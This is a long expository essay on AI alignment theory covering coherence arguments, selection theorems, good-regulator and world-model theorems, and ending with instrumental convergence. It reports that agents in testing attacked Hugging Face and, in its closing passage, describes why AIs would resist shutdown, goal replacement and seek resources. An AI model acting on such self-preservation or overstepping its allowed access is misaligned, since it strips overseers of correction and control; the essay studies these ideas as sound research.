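An AI that never chose a dominated strategy would waste nothing it cared about, but it might not try to achieve anything in the world. Most forecasts about superintelligence depend on the AI being goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines this as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A very capable agent of this kind would probably be better than people at getting what it wanted, so any mismatch between its goals and ours would be dangerous. The question also affects how people design AI, because if every superintelligence had to maximise expected utility, designers could influence it only through its utility function.

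### Why a superintelligence should look coherent

Yudkowsky argues, in the Arbital entry that describes the taxi rides, that we should expect any strong and general process of improvement to remove waste like the circular trip when a better alternative is easy to find. This can happen without anyone knowing about coherence theorems. The agent might notice that it keeps losing money, its programmers might object to the fares, or reinforcement learning might give the round trip a low score.

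If a person could predict a specific, harmful inconsistency in a superintelligence's choices, the superintelligence could easily predict it too and correct itself in advance. People should therefore not expect to identify any large inconsistency beforehand. Similarly, a spectator watching Deep Blue couldn't point out its next blunder without being able to find better moves than it does.

This shows only that the agent will look coherent to people. Perfect coherence would take too much computation for any real agent, and Yudkowsky gives an example of a lapse that might occur. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical statement A is to be true, and it answers 30%. They then ask how likely it is that A and another statement, B, are both true. B is a useful step in proving A, so thinking about B makes the agent more confident in A, and it answers 60%. "A and B" can't be more likely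 than A alone, but the agent never held both opinions at the same moment.

Yudkowsky lists several loopholes. An inconsistency might not harm the agent at all, so removing it wouldn't be worth even a little computing power. People could then predict the inconsistency, but nobody could exploit it. The process that produced the agent might also fail to remove one kind of inconsistency, though the agent would then remove it itself unless it was willing to tolerate it. Or there may be a better theory of rational choice than expected utility. Yudkowsky thinks humanity hasn't been around long enough to rule this out, and an agent that followed such a theory might violate the usual axioms without being worse off.

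Another loophole is that somebody might build a very capable system by brute force, running known algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware, and prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. Such a system could still have inconsistencies. In Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (2015), Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have been under strong and general optimisation pressure. He reasoned that the practical ways of building powerful agents tend to involve such pressure, and that powerful agents would also apply it to themselves.

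One commenter would have given the claim a probability of more than 95%, but found the brute-force exception puzzling, because a known algorithm such as Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route through a network, can already be highly optimised. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what "highly optimised" means. Yudkowsky himself advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if the AI turned out not to be coherent.

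### Every behaviour maximises something

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that a superintelligence would look like an expected utility maximiser to us, but he argues that this tells us almost nothing about what it would do. Take any agent, and let h be a complete history of the world up to some moment. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

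The agent scores 1 at every step and any other way of behaving scores less, so the agent maximises U perfectly. (If actions can affect how long the agent lasts, U also has to stay at 0 after the first departure from the agent's actual policy. Otherwise, a robot that was going to break down after three steps, for a total of 3, could score 12 by doing something else at the third step and surviving for ten more.)

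Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches, perhaps because its motors are connected to a random number generator. It isn't pursuing anything, but some utility function gives the highest score to exactly those twitches. Nobody can exploit the robot, because it has no preferences that a trader could use to exploit it. A commenter suggested that it might still be a threat, since it could seize resources to make sure it went on twitching, but it isn't trying to twitch. If it breaks down, the utility function that describes its behaviour gave the highest score to breaking down at that moment.

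The robot is hardly intelligent, but Shah points out that a system could contain a very accurate model of the world and still not use it to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but we know this from what people want from their machines, not from coherence theorems.

The theorems require even less of an agent in a world without chance. The agent would only need to rank outcomes consistently, and three of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would add little or nothing to that requirement. An AI that could foresee everything would presumably be at least as dangerous as one that faced uncertainty, so the danger must come from which outcomes the AI ranks highly, not from how it handles lotteries, and the axioms allow any ranking.

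The familiar warning that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe has the same gap. Suppose a function assigns 1 or 0 to each possible history, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst harm the mistake can cause is a stubbed toe. The warning is much more convincing when the mistake concerns something general, such as whether people care about their experiences being real, but an agent with that kind of utility function already has a goal.

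A reviewer of Shah's post thought Shah had refuted a claim that Yudkowsky didn't make. In the reviewer's reading, coherence arguments start with an agent that has goals and conclude that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but in making it the reviewer concedes Shah's main point, because the goals are now an assumption. Shah notes that Omohundro's paper has the same structure, since it defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals before it argues for utility maximisation. The reviewer also admitted that the conclusion isn't very useful unless we restrict what the utility function can be.

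### Restricting what the agent can care about

Shah's construction works because it lets utility depend on anything, including the actions themselves. Grace compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped the traveller, who wanted to visit Paris for a while and then go back.

One way to rule out such excuses is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a particular time. If a state consists of a location and a bank balance, and the agent prefers more money to less, then the taxi passenger is clearly worse off.

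However, this restriction also rules out many reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. A musician might want to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Whether either has succeeded depends on more than the state of the world at any one moment. People who care about keeping promises or telling the truth care about how things happen as well as how they end up.

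The restriction doesn't even rule out every excuse. The world never returns to exactly the same state, so the passenger could say that being in Berkeley with memories of San Jose is different from being there without them. An agent that is indifferent between all states can also do anything without violating an axiom. Such indifference would be very unlikely, since two utilities drawn at random from a continuous range are almost never equal. But an observer also has to guess what the agent believes, and strange enough beliefs can make any action look sensible.

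A commenter on this problem proposed treating histories as the same outcome if nothing that shapes agents is likely to favour one over another. No company, programmer or evolutionary process favours a particular random pattern of twitching in a robot, so all such patterns count as one outcome, and no utility function can reward a particular pattern. The claim that optimised agents appear coherent then rules out some behaviour. But to group histories in this way, we need to know what people and other optimising processes favour. Predictions of the agent's goals depend mostly on this knowledge and much less on the coherence theorem.

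Considering what an agent would do in other situations also helps, as long as the description of outcomes stays fixed. A single ride from Berkeley to San Francisco fits many rankings of Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose. But if the agent would also pay to go from San Francisco to San Jose, and from San Jose to Berkeley, no ranking fits all three choices. This is true even if the agent only ever takes the first ride.

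We can make these judgements fairly easily for many actual systems. The bacterium *E. coli* has limited energy and swims in search of food, so a biologist can ask whether it could have found as much food with less energy. The answer might be yes, so coherence implies something definite about the bacterium. Shah's objection is strongest when all we know about an AI is that it is very intelligent, and a general forecast about superintelligence has to cover that case.

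### Coherence as a pressure

Grace agreed that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directedness, but she thought that Shah and others, such as Richard Ngo, had drawn too strong a conclusion from this. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could still make some behaviours much more likely than others. She also argued that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it actually believes and prefers, not on whether an outsider can invent preferences that fit its actions.

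She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, so an observer who sees only behaviour can't tell them apart. But the second couple have a reason to settle their argument, and when they do, their car will probably drive off.

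An AI could have a conflict of the same kind. In another of Grace's examples, an assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. This outcome is ideal under some utility function, perhaps one that values talking to gym salespeople. But if the assistant only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

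Grace describes three ways such reasons could affect an AI. The AI might reform itself; its builders or training process might make it more coherent; or coherent agents might do better in competition. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to examine themselves. In their online supplement, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they compare this to how people notice and try to resolve tensions between their values, and they warn that an AI wouldn't by default change itself in the way we'd want.

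The second route can work even on an agent with no internal conflict. Suppose an AI values a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. Its preferences are coherent because it cares what day it is. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball just before the AI buys one for $15 on a Tuesday, the two together have wasted money, which gives the owner a reason to change the AI.

Grace next claims that agents usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. She expects an agent that becomes more coherent to resemble its old self with fewer conflicts. If it used to trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a number such as twelve, and is very unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less. A company makes little progress if it replaces its chief executive every few months with someone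 who reverses the last one's plans. It would make more if it kept any one of them. Few ways of becoming more coherent would therefore produce something like the twitching robot, although someone could build one deliberately.

This is plausible for agents that begin with ordinary preferences about money, points or clicks, but Grace offers it as a hypothesis and says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary for her research group, AI Impacts, she lists what has to be true before an agent will reform itself. The agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be difficult if its preferences are spread across many mechanisms. The likely loss has to be large enough to deserve attention, and the agent has to be able to change its own preferences.

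It also has to respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, which it might not do. The taxi passenger could conclude that they had wasted their money, or that losing money is good, since the loss resulted from a series of rides that were each an improvement. Their preferences support both conclusions, so something else has to determine which one they draw.

### What consistency is worth

Even an agent that could make itself consistent might do better to put its effort into something else. An agent loses something to a money pump only if somebody else knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. For example, if an AI has circular preferences involving a rare mineral, nobody can exploit them without a supply of the mineral.

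Consistent preferences also offer little protection against the usual ways people take advantage of one another, such as threats, fraud or knowing the stock market better. An AI that wanted to avoid losing money might do better to learn finance than to make its preferences consistent. Competition doesn't always remove inconsistency from organisations either. Companies in highly competitive markets still let their boards vote, and a board's majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. For example, if three members rank three plans XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

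Choosing exactly as an expected utility maximiser would is also computationally intractable for an agent that makes fine distinctions between possible states of the world. The agent could use a cruder description of the world or approximate, but it would give something up either way.

An AI that builds a consistent successor may also dislike the result. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which its maker considers a change for the worse.

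The pressure towards consistency remains, but these points suggest that an AI is most likely to become consistent in situations that come up often, especially those where people could exploit it. It might remain inconsistent elsewhere for as long as it exists. This fits Yudkowsky's exception for harmless inconsistencies, although his argument sets no clear limit on how many there might be.

In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), a blogger who posts as DragonGod makes a more basic objection to the usual picture of a coherent AI. In that picture, which DragonGod calls strong coherence, a system chooses its actions, at least approximately, to maximise a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod instead describes values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts and grow stronger when they lead to reward. An agent might care about dogs in some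 contexts and diamonds in others. It could compare the two on a common scale when it needed to avoid waste, without using that scale for every decision. DragonGod presents this as speculation and has low confidence in it.

According to one reply, most of this picture is correct, but we should still expect AI agents to be goal-directed. An agent's values would come to interfere with each other less, and the agent would resolve the conflicts it noticed among things it cared about. But it wouldn't want to become a utility maximiser in every respect, because some of the changes would go against its present values. This also seems the most natural reading of the pressure Grace describes, since the agents that change under it keep most of what they cared about before.

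Others replied that an agent with loose, changeable values might build a strongly coherent one, much as people with such values are trying to build AI. In principle, a programmer can put any mind inside a loop that generates plans, scores them and carries out the best. DragonGod objected that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligence this way, and that we can only find one through a search process such as training. A commenter answered that this could change within a few years, particularly if AIs did the research. Both sides may be right, since DragonGod's argument concerns what training tends to produce and the replies concern what someone could eventually build on purpose.

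### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), defending their own AI work against critics, described *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. *Resources for Chapter 3*, another part of the book's online supplement, argues for goal-directedness from what an AI can do. It claims that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. Here, an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human feelings.

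This definition avoids Shah's objection, because a twitching robot doesn't steer anything. But Yudkowsky and Soares then need a reason to think that impressive abilities require steering. A common argument is that, to solve an unfamiliar problem, a system has to think of possible plans, predict what each would lead to, judge whether that would be good enough, and try again if it wouldn't. It can't make that judgement without some standard for what counts as good.

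A commenter on Shah's post pointed out that Google Maps does something similar on a small scale. It searches for the best route but doesn't try to get the driver to the destination. Critics of the comparison replied that Google Maps works within a map its makers supplied, whereas a general intelligence would build its own model of the world and could discover that resources help with almost any plan. They added that leaving people to carry out an AI's plans wouldn't make much difference if they followed plans they didn't understand. These are reasonable points about very capable planners, but they don't show that a system which applies a standard to each plan on request must also have a lasting goal of its own.

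The dispute over Shah's post resumed in 2026, when a commenter argued that the objection had missed the point. The commenter said that although someone can always invent an infinite preference for histories that contain a particular loop of trades, reinforcement learning that scores later outcomes would penalise an agent for repeating the loop and so remove any such preference. The commenter cited that July's attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The attack is some evidence that trained agents can pursue an outcome through many obstacles, but much weaker evidence that their preferences are consistent.

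A reply to this comment gives the clearest account of what Shah showed by dividing the argument into two parts. The first is a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is the claim that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Coherence arguments concern the second part, and Shah's objection is that people had left out the first. Training could supply the missing reason, since developers already reward AIs for results, particularly on tasks where a program can check the answer. The writer of the reply strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but notes that no theorem rules out the alternatives and thinks these may be important for making AI safe.

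The coherence argument therefore holds only in a conditional form. If an AI already cares about outcomes that people would recognise, and something pushes it to achieve them more efficiently, then it will tend to lose the inconsistencies that are harmful, common and easy to fix, and will pursue those outcomes more effectively as a result. It needn't end up with a single utility function that covers every situation. The conclusion still depends on the AI caring about outcomes, on the pressure being strong enough to outweigh the drawbacks of reform, and on reform leaving the AI's original concerns largely intact.

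## Selection theorems: what evolution, markets and training favour

Whether an AI becomes more consistent depends on what its training, makers and competitors reward, and the coherence theorems leave out all three. Selection theorems start with a process or standard that keeps some agents and discards others, and show what the survivors must be like.

### The parts of a selection theorem

A selection theorem has three parts: a form of selection, a class of environments in which it operates, and a constraint that the survivors must meet. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth notes that animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and says he would like to see this turned into a theorem. That would require stating what natural selection rewards, describing the environments in which an animal does well by staying put, and proving that the survivors there lack a central controller.

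The selection in a selection theorem can be a mechanism or a criterion. A mechanism is a process that changes or removes agents, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network. A criterion is a condition that survivors meet and other agents don't, such as never choosing a dominated strategy, and it doesn't specify the process that selects them. The coherence theorems use criteria, and Wentworth counts them as selection theorems because we'd expect a dominated strategy to lose out, all else equal. Criteria are easier to work with because a mathematician can start from the property they hope to prove and look for a condition that guarantees it. The risks are that the condition implicitly assumes the conclusion, or that no real process applies it.

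Selection can act only on weaknesses that the environment exposes. Birds on an island without predators can lose the ability to fly, and this does them no harm until a predator arrives. Assuming a wider range of situations makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, because the real setting must then contain all those situations.

The constraint can concern behaviour or internal structure. A pocket calculator and a printed table of sums may give the same answers, but only the calculator does arithmetic. Wentworth ultimately wants to know about structure. He uses "type signature" to mean what an agent's parts are, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system that contains them. If researchers knew that training produces networks with a separate component for goals, they could look for that component and inspect it. Knowing only that a network behaves as though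 it had a goal helps them much less, and most existing theorems establish only facts about behaviour.

A reviewer of *Selection Theorems* compares the research programme to the theory of how fast algorithms can run. A program that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items has to distinguish every order in which the list might arrive. Ten items can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and no comparison is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining orders, so no such program can sort every list of ten with fewer than 22 comparisons. This is true on any computer and in any programming language. The reviewer hopes for equally general results about AI, and argues that it is often easier to describe where a process ends than any particular point along the way.

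The comparison is a good one, but the sorting result doesn't depend on any assumption about selection pressure. It covers every program that sorts correctly, however the program came about, whereas a claim about what evolution or training favours also needs evidence that they favour it. The reviewer also doubts whether the AI systems that matter will all be agents. A language model that has only learned to predict text doesn't fit that description well.

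### The Kelly criterion

A betting problem shows how selection can favour something other than what anybody set out to maximise. Suppose a gambler can bet again and again on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A winning bet returns the stake and as much again, and a losing bet forfeits the stake. The gambler always stakes the same fraction f of their current wealth, so a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because the gains and losses multiply, the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

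g(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f).

The growth rate is highest at f = 0.2, where wealth grows by about 2% per bet. Choosing the stake with the highest growth rate is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956 while at Bell Labs. The table compares four stakes over ten bets for a gambler who starts with $1.

| Stake | Expected wealth after ten bets | Wealth after six wins and four losses | Growth rate per bet |
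|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.22 | $1.16 | 1.5% |
| 20% | $1.48 | $1.22 | 2.0% |
| 40% | $2.16 | $0.98 | −0.2% |
| 100% | $6.19 | $0 | Ruin at the first loss |

Staking everything gives by far the highest expected wealth, but that average comes entirely from the 0.6% of gamblers who win all ten bets and finish with $1,024. Everyone else ends up with nothing. The gap between expected and typical results widens as the number of bets grows. Over 1,000 bets with a typical 600 wins, a gambler who stakes 20% each time multiplies their money by more than 500 million, while one who stakes 40% loses over 90% of it.

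Suppose a firm that wants to maximise its expected profit releases a range of trading programs that all bet on the same events and reinvest what they earn. After enough bets, nearly all the money will be in programs that stake close to 20% of their wealth each time. An observer would describe these programs as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, a utility function on which going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. Nobody at the firm chose that utility function, but the programs that fit it end up with the money because returns compound.

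Which behaviour selection favours depends on the environment. Suppose some animals take a gamble that leaves each with two offspring 60% of the time and none otherwise, while cautious animals average 1.2 offspring when things go well and 0.8 when they don't. If each animal's luck is independent, a large population of gamblers grows by 20% a generation and the cautious population by only 4%, so selection favours gambling. If the odds are the same but all the animals share the same luck, for example because a drought affects them all at once, the first bad year wipes out the gamblers and only the cautious animals remain. A forecast that "selection favours expected utility maximisers" therefore leaves open which utility function they maximise, which in this example depends on whether the risks are shared.

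### Whether markets select accurate traders

Economists have long asked whether markets select for accurate beliefs, with traders who predict well taking money from the rest until the others hold a negligible share. Suppose Ana and Ben bet every day on the weather where it rains on 60% of days. Ana believes this, while Ben puts the chance at 50%. Each day, they both spend all their money on tickets for rain and tickets for dry weather, split in proportion to their beliefs, as someone with logarithmic utility would. The holders of the winning tickets share the whole pot.

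On a wet day, every dollar bet on rain earns the same return. Ana had 60% of her money on rain and Ben had 50%, so the ratio of her wealth to his is multiplied by 1.2. On a dry day, it is multiplied by 0.8. These are the same multipliers as the Kelly gambler's, so the ratio grows by about 2% a day and Ana eventually has almost everything.

In 2000 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a much more general result for complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately survive and those whose predictions stay worse vanish, whatever their attitudes to risk. The proof compares how much each trader would value one more dollar to spend. The ratio of Ben's valuation to Ana's rises as evidence mounts that her beliefs fit the weather better than his, and it grows without limit as that evidence does. Total output is bounded,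 so the value of an extra dollar to Ana cannot fall towards zero. The ratio can therefore grow without limit only if Ben's spending shrinks towards nothing.

Attitude to risk set the Kelly gambler apart from the others, but it doesn't affect who survives here, because traders choose how much to save as well as how to bet. Survival does depend on patience. Suppose Ana spends 5% of her wealth each round and Ben spends 1%. The ratio of her wealth to his then falls about 4% a round through spending and rises only 2% through her better predictions, so Ben ends up with nearly all the wealth even though his beliefs are still mistaken. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 2006 that survival in complete markets of this kind depends only on beliefs and patience, and that this result can fail when markets are incomplete.

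The reason is that other traders may have no way to profit from a mistake. Suppose traders can buy only shares in a farm, not weather tickets. If Ben overestimates future harvests, he may save more than Ana to buy shares. She can't bet against his forecast directly, and his extra saving can leave him richer than her. Real markets don't offer claims on every event, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they eliminate irrational traders. The claim that competition will make AIs rational has the same weakness.

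### What the good regulator theorem shows

Other theorems concern world models. A world model is whatever lets an agent predict what its surroundings will do, including how they'll respond to its actions. If every capable agent must have one, we can infer that a superintelligence would have one without knowing its goals.

The best-known claim of this kind is the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator here observes the state of a system and responds to keep some outcome steady, and it does well if the outcome is predictable. Conant and Ashby argued that random responses don't help. If two responses to the same state lead to different outcomes, picking between them at random makes the outcome less predictable, so the regulator could do at least as well by always using one of them. So at least one of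 the best regulators gives a fixed response to each state, and they called this mapping from states to responses a model.

The good regulator theorem is much weaker than the title of its paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Richens and Everitt (2024) object in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the fixed rule linking the system's state to the regulator's response could be trivial. A rule that gives the same response in every state would qualify, but studying it would teach nobody anything about the system.

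Wentworth's repair, the Gooder Regulator theorem, adds a delay and a variety of tasks. Suppose a forecaster studies the morning's weather readings, writes a short note and throws the readings away. In the evening, she has to make a decision using only the note. If the decision is always whether to carry an umbrella, the note need only contain "yes" or "no". If it could be any bet on rain at any odds, the note has to contain the probability of rain. Wentworth proved more generally that when the possible decisions are varied enough, a regulator that always chooses as well as it can must keep all the information its observations contain about the state of the system. The shortest note that is sufficient is equivalent to a Bayesian probability distribution over the system's possible states.

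Virgo and colleagues take a different approach, which covers every good regulator but requires less for something to count as a model. They describe the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in discrete steps, and specify which combinations of their states count as good, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if some set of good combinations is closed, meaning that the agent and environment never leave it once they are in it.

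An observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that go with it in the closed set. For example, if a thermostat's heater runs only when the room is between 19 and 22 °C, an observer can interpret the running heater as a belief that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. After each new input, the beliefs include every possibility that a careful reasoner would still allow, although the agent may forget things the reasoner would remember.

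A doorstop passes this test with one state and one unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere it should be. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one also passes, with beliefs that change in detail as the evidence comes in. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether a successful agent's model will be rich or empty, and Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always begin by building a model. They also hold that the model depends as much on the observer as on the agent, since someone else could attribute different goals and beliefs to the same machine.

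### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt derive a much richer model by requiring much more of the agent, which must keep making good decisions after its environment changes. They ask whether such an agent must know what causes what, not just which things tend to occur together.

The agent makes a single decision, with known payoffs, in an environment described by a set of variables. It is told how the environment has changed and must choose well without retraining. The changes include setting any variable to a particular value, altering any variable by a rule that depends only on that variable, and random mixtures of these. The theorem also assumes that no single choice is best in every environment, since an agent with such a choice could ignore the environment.

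Under these conditions, someone who sees only the agent's choices can work out the causal relations and probabilities of everything that influences the payoff, except in environments with finely tuned coincidences. If the agent always chooses perfectly, the reconstruction is exact. If its expected payoff falls slightly short of the best possible (a shortfall known as regret), the errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

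The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a whole ward for an infection. Treatment is worth +1 for a patient who has the infection and −1 for one who doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. We want to know how likely she thinks a certain drug makes the infection. We tell her that a fraction q of the patients have taken the drug, and that the rest are certainly free of infection. If p is the chance of infection after taking the drug, the average value of treatment is

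q · p − q · (1 − p) − (1 − q) = 2qp − 1.

She should start treating once q exceeds 1/(2p), so if she switches at q = 62.5%, p must be 80%. A similar exercise for patients kept off the drug gives their chance of infection, and if it differs, the drug affects infection. By varying the changes, we can work backwards through all the variables that matter.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They reconstructed causal models from the choices of simulated agents, including agents with some regret. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any such change.

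The theorem does not cover agents whose decisions affect the variables that determine their payoff, which include most robots and most AI agents that act in several steps. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these agents and say that excluding them mainly simplifies the proofs. The full conclusion also does not apply to an agent that copes with only a few kinds of change, though such an agent may still have to know some of the causal relations.

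### General agents and world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. The probabilities that each action leads from one state to another never change, and these probabilities are the world model that the theorem recovers.

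A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen eventually and then switching on the dishwasher at the next step, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. This assumption of competence replaces the axioms of consistent preference, and Richens and colleagues consider it easier to defend because people can measure competence.

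The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a robot will try a sticky door 100 times, and must first press one of two buttons. It achieves its goal if it presses the left button and the door opens at most r times, or if it presses the right button and the door opens more than r times. When r is low, a competent robot presses right. If it switches to left at r = 30, the door must open about 30% of the time. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

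For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The model therefore becomes more accurate as the agent fails less and as it masters longer goals, and halving the error takes goals about four times as long. If P is 50%, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, and a significant one for people worried about rare accidents. With the same δ and n, the bound for a transition that happens 1% of the time is 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability, so the agent might not know that the event can happen.

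Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants, but not how likely that result is. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing definite about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

A general agent may also know less about causes than a robust one. Suppose a barometer falls whenever a storm arrives and the agent can't move the needle. The agent can pursue every goal in its usual surroundings without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know if someone jams the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

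Their experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could manage deeper goals. However much training they had, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's main assumption, so its error bound guarantees nothing. The model recovered from their choices was still accurate on average, and its average error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. This is direct evidence for a transfer premise, since a property proved for agents that are competent at every goal also held, on average, for agents that weren't. But it comes from one small artificial environment.

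*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. Random choice makes the estimates worse, but the agent must still learn a world model if δ is below one half. The paper also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough for agents that don't randomise, which greatly reduces the number of tasks the agent has to master.

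He also notices that the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that presses the correct button at the start can then wander at random and still do as well as possible. The proof therefore works much like a series of bets on the environment's probabilities, and an agent that places every bet correctly knows those probabilities. This makes the theorem less surprising than its title suggests, because its criterion nearly contains its conclusion. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might be false if goals carried a penalty for taking too long. It can also fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of what is really the case, since an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be perfect at such goals while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations.

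Both theorems constrain behaviour. They establish that the agent's policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues are clear that this doesn't mean the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy their theorem without making any predictions. No real system has enough memory to store such a table for a rich environment. This is a good reason to expect something more like a working model, but it isn't part of the proof.

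People already cite the result to support engineering decisions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate the environments AI agents act in, describes it as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. That is a fair summary, given the theorem's assumptions. But the theorem doesn't imply that engineers need to build a world model separately, because it applies equally to an agent that learned one during ordinary training.

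### Whether gradient descent applies this selection

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A program scores the network on a sample of tasks, calculates how each weight affects the score, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. To apply a selection theorem to a trained AI, we need to know whether this process selects in the way the theorem assumes.

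The question matters less for the world-model theorems because, like the bound on sorting, they apply to any agent that performs well enough, whatever produced it. An engineer could in principle test the agent and ignore its history. But the theorems require guaranteed performance for every goal or every change, while training improves average performance on the tasks the developers included. A network can have an excellent average and still fail completely in some cases, as the agents in the 20-state environment did. Still, that experiment suggests that a good average may be enough for a fairly accurate world model, which is encouraging for applying the theorem to real systems.

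Training data set a harder limit. Richens and Everitt stress that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean that training will produce one. If the data show only that two things are correlated, and nothing else indicates which causes which, no learning method can recover the direction of causation. Their theorem then implies that training can't produce an agent that is robust to every change, however strong the pressure to create one.

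Theorems about internal structure would depend even more on the details of training, because many different networks can achieve the same score and those details affect which one gradient descent finds. *Selection Theorems* allows for results about "broad" optima, which are solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. The idea is that a process of small adjustments is more likely to find and keep such a solution, so a proof that broad solutions share some structure would be evidence about what training produces. The result would still have to be checked against real trained networks.

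Even when a program is trained on exactly the objective in the theorem, its behaviour can differ from what the theorem predicts. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a program to bet on the 60% coin, and the reward is its final wealth after ten bets. The best policy by that measure is to stake everything, which has an expected final wealth of $6.19, against $1.48 for the Kelly stake. But the program estimates expected wealth from samples. If it plays 100 games between adjustments, there is a 55% chance that staking everything ends in ruin in all of them, which makes the policy look worthless. In the remaining batches, one or two wins of $1,024 make it look far better than it is. The program's final policy will therefore depend on how many games it plays between adjustments and how strongly it reacts to a rare win. Neither factor is part of Kelly's criterion or the criterion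 of highest expected wealth.

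## Theorems about goals that most agents would share

Selection theorems describe the agents that would survive a particular selection process. Theorists can also ignore an agent's origin and ask what would be useful to it whatever its goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals.

### The informal thesis

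In the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner imagines three AIs with unrelated goals: making paperclips, getting blue pixels in a webcam image, and making people look happy. None of them values staying switched on for its own sake, but each would achieve less if someone switched it off. Each could also achieve more with extra computers, and would achieve less of its current goal if someone replaced that goal with another.

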